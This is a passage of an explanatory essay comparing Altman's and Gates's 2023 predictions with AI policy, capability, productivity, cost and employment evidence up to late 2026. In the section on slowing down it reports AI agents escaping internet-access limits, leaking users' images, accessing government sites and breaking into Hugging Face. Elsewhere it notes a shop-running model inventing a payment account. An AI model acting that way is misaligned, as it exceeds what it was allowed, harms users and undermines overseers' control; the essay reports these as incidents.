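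Altman addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the meeting as the Council's first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. He asked for common tests so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. He also said that companies should not train a model without a strong case that it would stay under human control. This goes further than the podcast in one respect, because the check would come before training begins. He didn't say who would judge whether the case was strong.

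Altman was asking for American leadership of this project even though President Trump had told the UN the day before that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI.

### Slowing down

On the podcast Altman called AI an "unstoppable technological course" because its value was too great. He and his co-founders had explained this more fully in May 2023, writing that the cost of building superintelligence was falling and more groups were trying to build it. They thought that stopping these groups would take something like worldwide surveillance, and that even this might fail.

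Altman said at the Security Council that OpenAI had "unilaterally slowed down in the past" and would do so again, Stanciuc reported. Both statements can be true, since one company can delay a model while the rest of the field continues. But he had advised Gates to avoid anything that sounded like a request for a slowdown, and in 2026 he and OpenAI were openly discussing a slowdown.

OpenAI disclosed on 30 November that it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. It did so after a series of security incidents, according to 凤凰网's summary of TechCrunch's reporting. In one, an agent found a gap in OpenAI's limits on internet access and reached public chatbot services, which led to a leak of users' images. Others involved unauthorised access to government websites. In July, OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during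 an internal test.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a different kind of delay on the same day. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted this. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A six-week delay at one company gains very little time if its smaller-scale research and its competitors continue. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) noted that both companies had released new models within a week of their first calls to "pace the frontier".

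Altman and Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on 30 November. They proposed a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, which the industry would raise as its confidence in safety grew. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards whenever a model crossed a threshold. The proposal limits the level that capabilities reach, whereas Altman and his co-founders had suggested in 2023 limiting how fast they grow. The new limit needs an inspectorate even more than the 2023 version did, because every developer would be tempted to go slightly over it. Altman and Brockman did not explain how anyone would enforce it.

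### What exists in December 2026

Several organisations now do parts of what Altman described, but no single one does all of it.

| Arrangement | What it supplies | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Expert assessments and a meeting open to all countries | Any right to inspect |
| National AI safety institutes | Specialists who can test models | Power over companies in most countries |
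| US pre-release framework | Government access to top models up to 30 days before release | Other countries, and a legal duty to take part |
| EU AI Act | A compute threshold, with powers to evaluate models and fine developers | Authority over models that companies don't offer in the EU |
| US–China talks | Contact between the two countries whose consent matters most | An inspection body |
| Planned industry standards body | Common rules for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Independence from the companies |

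The industry body would be modelled on the American organisation that oversees brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). It would be the first stage that Altman and his co-founders described in 2023, in which companies voluntarily adopt some of the rules.

The American framework comes closest to Altman's test before deployment. Trump's executive order of June 2026 calls it voluntary and says it does not require licensing. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice. The framework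 gives one government considerable power over releases, but other countries cannot check how it uses that power. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

Congress is considering a draft bill, the SAFE AI Act, that is closer to Altman's idea of inspectors. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Because the evaluators would be American officials in American companies, the bill avoids the diplomatic problem of international inspections but does not solve it.

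American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in September, and the White House was due to host Xi Jinping the day after Altman's speech. Curi (2026) reported in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways* that OpenAI published its proposed standards between the talks and the visit. An agreement between the two governments would matter more to an inspectorate than any number of endorsements from countries without large computing clusters.

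The European Union has found one way around Gates's objection. It can demand information from American developers that want to sell in Europe, without needing Washington's consent. But this works much less well for models that companies keep for their own use, and Altman had wanted inspectors to see models during training.

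## Jobs, cheap intelligence and human purpose

Altman expected that AI would take over more and more of people's work, intelligence would become almost free, and people would then have to find a purpose other than work. He thought this had barely begun, because the systems of 2023 could do tasks but "certainly can't do jobs".

### From tasks to jobs

Altman expected the next step to be "a little agent" that could write a whole program and ask a few questions along the way. He said an AI might "someday" start and run a company, and that an AI might later discover new physics.

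Agents now write whole programs. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, tracks their progress by the length of task they can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This length, called the time horizon, was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 the best public models had reached 27 hours, more than three working days, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

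The trend is more certain than the 27-hour figure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the assumptions about how long people need for each task, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if the human times were off by as much as one tester usually differs from another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3, and the 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62. The doublings also don't all represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for models than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

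Most jobs require people to succeed much more than half the time, so a higher success rate is more relevant to employment. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates extrapolated from METR's chart at 80% success with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own work. The extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap probably comes from comparing tidy test problems with the messier problems that make up office jobs.

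Jobs also require people to decide what is worth doing. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Altman's distinction between tasks and jobs therefore still holds, though the tasks AI can do have become very long.

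In 2025, Anthropic and the testing firm Andon Labs tried out the company stage on a small scale by letting a Claude model run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people filled the shelves. The shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and told customers to pay into an account it had made up. Newer models did better later that year, though customers could still talk them into bad deals.

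The physics stage has gone better. In February 2026 a group including the Harvard physicist Andrew Strominger published a result about gluons, the particles that bind quarks together. Physicists had generally assumed that one kind of gluon interaction could not happen, but the group showed that it could under special conditions. They had worked out small cases by hand. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified their expressions and proposed a formula covering every case, which another OpenAI model then proved in about 12 hours. The result is new physics, but the special conditions don't occur in an ordinary experiment. The physicists also chose the problem, whereas Altman had imagined an AI that someone could simply tell to discover something.

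### Three times faster

"Right now, maybe we can speed up a programmer 3x," Altman said, adding that this was "about what we see". One early experiment came fairly close, with programmers finishing 56% sooner, or about 2.3 times as fast. But *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) points out that the task was to write a very basic web server, and that a model has probably seen many of those in training.

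Becker and colleagues ran a harder test at METR. They asked 16 experienced developers for 246 real tasks from projects the developers knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards they believed AI had cut their time by 20%. The result applies to experts working on large, mature programs, and newcomers to such programs have more to gain from help. But the tools were more than a year newer than the ones Altman was describing, so his figure can't have been true of this kind of work in 2023.

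When METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools, developers from the original trial took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, though both results were also consistent with no speedup. The true gains were probably larger, because many developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who took part held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it.

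Researchers get Altman's figure again when they ask people how much faster they work with AI instead of timing them. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers early that year, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast. The same people gave lower estimates of how much more valuable their work had become, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times. METR attributes the gap to people using AI for extra tasks that weren't worth doing before, such as building an elaborate dashboard for a small set of data. Altman may have been passing on the impressions of enthusiastic users, which would explain why his figure was so high so early.

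Company records avoid the problem of self-reporting. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them to double their output with AI. Over ten months, pull requests (proposed changes to a program) rose from 21 to 44 a month per active developer. After accounting for changes that affected everyone at the company, they estimated the gain from AI at 1.46 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, but that figure wouldn't reflect slow-growing problems in the code.

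*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks the gains from writing code to releasing software, using data on more than 100,000 developers. With every generation of AI tools combined, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They saved 2.8 times as many sets of changes, close to Altman's threefold figure, but worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and released 1.3 times as much software. Someone still has to review the code, test it and decide that it is ready. More new apps appeared in the big app stores, but total use of new apps didn't rise.

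Altman said that faster programmers would do "qualitatively different things", as they did when high-level languages replaced punch cards. Data from He and colleagues hint at this. Managers, many of whom had written little code, increased their output by about 86% when they adopted AI. The new apps in the app stores are weaker evidence, since so many of them have almost no users.

### The speed of change

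Altman found it "a little scary" how fast people would have to adapt to AI. He wasn't worried about whether they could, since they had adapted to earlier technologies over a couple of generations.

AI may already be reducing employment among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from the payroll company ADP to study American employment since late 2022. In the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell 13% relative to less exposed work, while older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), by two economists at Anthropic, found no general rise in unemployment among exposed workers. However, young people were starting jobs in exposed occupations about 14% less often than in 2022, a difference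 that was barely statistically significant.

The two findings fit together if employers are hiring fewer beginners and keeping the staff they have. This may not show up in unemployment figures, because a graduate who can't get a programming job may take another one or stay at university. AI isn't the only possible cause, since interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors compared workers within the same companies, which removes some, but not all, of these effects. Their records also end in 2025, before most of the growth in METR's time horizons, so they are little help in judging how today's agents affect employment.

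Manual work has changed less. Altman pointed out that most people a decade earlier had predicted the reverse. He said OpenAI had started on robots too early and had shelved the project after struggling with "bad simulators and breaking tendons". In October 2025, 1X, a company OpenAI had invested in, began taking orders for a $20,000 household robot, but it still planned to have people steer the robot remotely through chores it hadn't learned.

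### Nearly free intelligence

Altman said OpenAI had cut the cost of running GPT-3 by a factor of 40 in a little over three years, and that of GPT-3.5 by nearly 10 in about one. For GPT-3, that is a factor of about 3.4 a year. He fairly described the progress as "way better than Moore's Law", the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. At that rate, a 40-fold gain takes more than ten years.

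Those were OpenAI's own costs for particular models. Customers care more about the price of a given level of ability, whichever model supplies it, and that has fallen even faster. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of the cheapest model that could match GPT-3.5 on a broad test of knowledge fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024, or about 19-fold a year. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. The fastest falls were recent and may not last, but even the slowest was faster than Altman's figure for GPT-3.

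People can still end up spending more, because the bill depends on how much they use:

spending = price per token × tokens per task × number of tasks

If the price per token falls tenfold, but a reasoning model writes 30 times as many tokens for each task and its user sets it twice as many tasks, spending rises sixfold. Something like this happened at the company that He and colleagues studied. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on one coding tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer. Pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7 times, so AI spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. The company's AI bill was moving away from zero, though the company had set no limit on use and $856 is still small beside a programmer's salary.

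Altman also said of the price at the time, $20 a month for ChatGPT with GPT-4, that "this is the highest it will ever be". He was soon right about GPT-4's level of ability, since OpenAI gave free users the more capable GPT-4o four months after the podcast came out. But the best available service became more expensive. In December 2024 OpenAI introduced a $200 subscription, and Altman said a month later that the company was losing money on it because people used it so much. By early 2026 Americans could choose between a free version and plans at $8, $20 and $200. Gates had asked about cost because he was concerned about fairness, and the results there are mixed. Poorer users get far more than they did in 2023, but the best models cost ten times as much.

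Altman expected nearly free intelligence to bring a "before-and-after transformation for society". How big a transformation depends on how much of the work still needs people. Demirer and colleagues estimated that AI's output and human effort are poor substitutes in making software, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. Take a single stage of the work at which the two count equally. If X is what AI supplies and H is human effort, the output is

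Y = [(X⁻³ + H⁻³) / 2]^(−1/3)

If both start at 1, Y is also 1. Doubling X then raises output by 21%, and making X infinite raises it by only 26%, because people can't check and finish the work any faster than before. Free intelligence would be disappointing under these conditions. The limit disappears if AI also takes over the human part, which has begun to happen. At He and colleagues' company, the share of pull requests that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood quotes Demirer as saying that AI can clear bottlenecks that don't depend on technical or institutional knowledge.

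### Cheap energy

Altman's "basic model of the world" had two halves, intelligence and energy. He said that if both became much cheaper, people could have far more of everything, and the poor would benefit most. He promised only cheaper intelligence, which was wise, because the price American households paid for electricity rose from about 16 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2023 to just over 17 in 2025. Solar panels and batteries have become much cheaper, but household bills also cover power lines, storm repairs and fuel.

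AI is now helping to make electricity more expensive. In the grid that serves much of the eastern United States, the price that power stations receive for promising to be available rose about ninefold for the year beginning in June 2025, and the grid's independent monitor attributed most of the cost to data centres. The prices of intelligence and energy are therefore connected, and progress on lowering one can set back progress on the other. Altman has invested heavily in a possible source of cheaper power, the fusion company Helion, which has promised to supply Microsoft with electricity from 2028.

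High electricity prices add little to the cost of answering an ordinary question. Altman wrote in 2025 that the average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours. At household prices, a dollar would buy enough electricity for about 17,000 such queries. An agent that works for hours uses far more electricity.

### What people would be for

Gates told Altman that three things worried him about very capable AI. A bad person might control it, though he hoped that good people with equally powerful systems would keep that risk small. The system might take control, which concerned him less, though he didn't say why. "The one that sort of befuddles me is human purpose," he said. Gates was ranking the worries by how puzzling he found them, not by how much harm they could do. A terrorist with an engineered virus would be much worse than a shortage of meaningful work, and equally powerful defenders might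 not help if a virus is easier to make than to stop.

Gates enjoys working on malaria and thinks he is good at it. He imagined a machine telling him, "Bill, go play pickleball, I've got malaria eradication." Altman said this was psychologically the hardest part of the work for him too, and that building AI "might be the last hard thing I ever do".

A person can lose an income, a purpose, or the knowledge that somebody needs their work, and these losses are easy to confuse. In Gates's example, he still has his fortune and might find a new purpose in pickleball, but the work of eradicating malaria no longer needs him. That would be wonderful for everyone else, since the disease kills roughly 600,000 people a year, and he could hardly justify delaying the work for his own satisfaction. For most people, the loss of income would come first, because they depend on their wages.

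Altman replied that people "will find new things to do" in a post-scarcity world, where machines supply most goods and services cheaply and without human labour. They might decide which galaxy they like instead of solving malaria. They would also keep doing things for one another and playing "our human games for other humans". Chess supports the idea that games can still give people purpose. Computers have beaten the best human players since the 1990s, yet huge numbers of people still play, study and watch the game. But nothing outside a chess game depends on the result, while much of the meaning in a nurse's or malaria researcher's work comes from the people who depend on it. Altman's suggestion that people will still do things for each other answers this better, because a machine that cures malaria doesn't replace a friend. He was "very confident" that it would all work out, but he gave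 no further argument.

Gates said his own mind was too "shaped around scarcity" to see how people would manage without it, and wondered whether a generation that grew up without scarcity would do better. There is some evidence for this from Germany. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb reported in *Changing Identity* (2014) that long-term unemployed people became noticeably more satisfied with life when they officially retired, although their days hardly changed. Apparently, much of their unhappiness had come from the expectation that they should be working. Losing work might hurt much less if nobody were expected to work. However, those retirees had worked in the past and lived in a country that still depended on human labour.

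### A thousand dollars a month

Altman helped pay for one of the largest American experiments on giving people money. OpenResearch, a non-profit he started, recruited 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 with low or modest incomes in Texas and Illinois. From late 2020, 1,000 participants chosen at random received $1,000 a month for three years with no conditions, and the other 2,000 received $50 a month for comparison.

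According to the first results, published in July 2024, the people who got $1,000 worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group and were about two percentage points less likely to be employed. They used most of the freed time for leisure, and they spent more money on food, rent and helping other people. Stress and mental distress fell in the first year, but the improvement had faded by the second. The researchers found no clear sign that people had used the money to move into better jobs.

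So a modest income didn't make people stop working, and it didn't make them lastingly happier either. We can't infer much about post-scarcity from either result, because the participants knew the payments would end and $1,000 a month was too little for most of them to live on. Most importantly, employers still needed them, whereas Gates was worried about a future in which people are no longer needed.

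### What they have said since

Altman has since put more weight on people's interest in each other. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he argued that people have a lasting advantage over AI because they care what other people think and do, and don't care much about machines. He also wrote that a subsistence farmer of a thousand years ago would think many modern jobs were fake, though the people who do them find them important. This is a good argument that new kinds of work can feel meaningful. But it doesn't show that employers will pay for human work once a machine can do it more cheaply, since the farmer's descendants found new jobs partly because no machine could do them. On income, Altman suggested in May 2024 that everyone get a share of an AI system's computing power, which they could use, sell or donate.

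Gates has become more definite since the podcast, when he said only that the chance of his malaria example coming true within 20 years was "not zero". In February 2025 he told the television host Jimmy Fallon that within a decade people would not be needed for most things, and that making goods and growing food would eventually be solved problems. He thought people would keep some activities, such as baseball, because nobody would want to watch computers play it. Medicine may be different, because a patient who wants the most accurate diagnosis may not care whether a person makes it.
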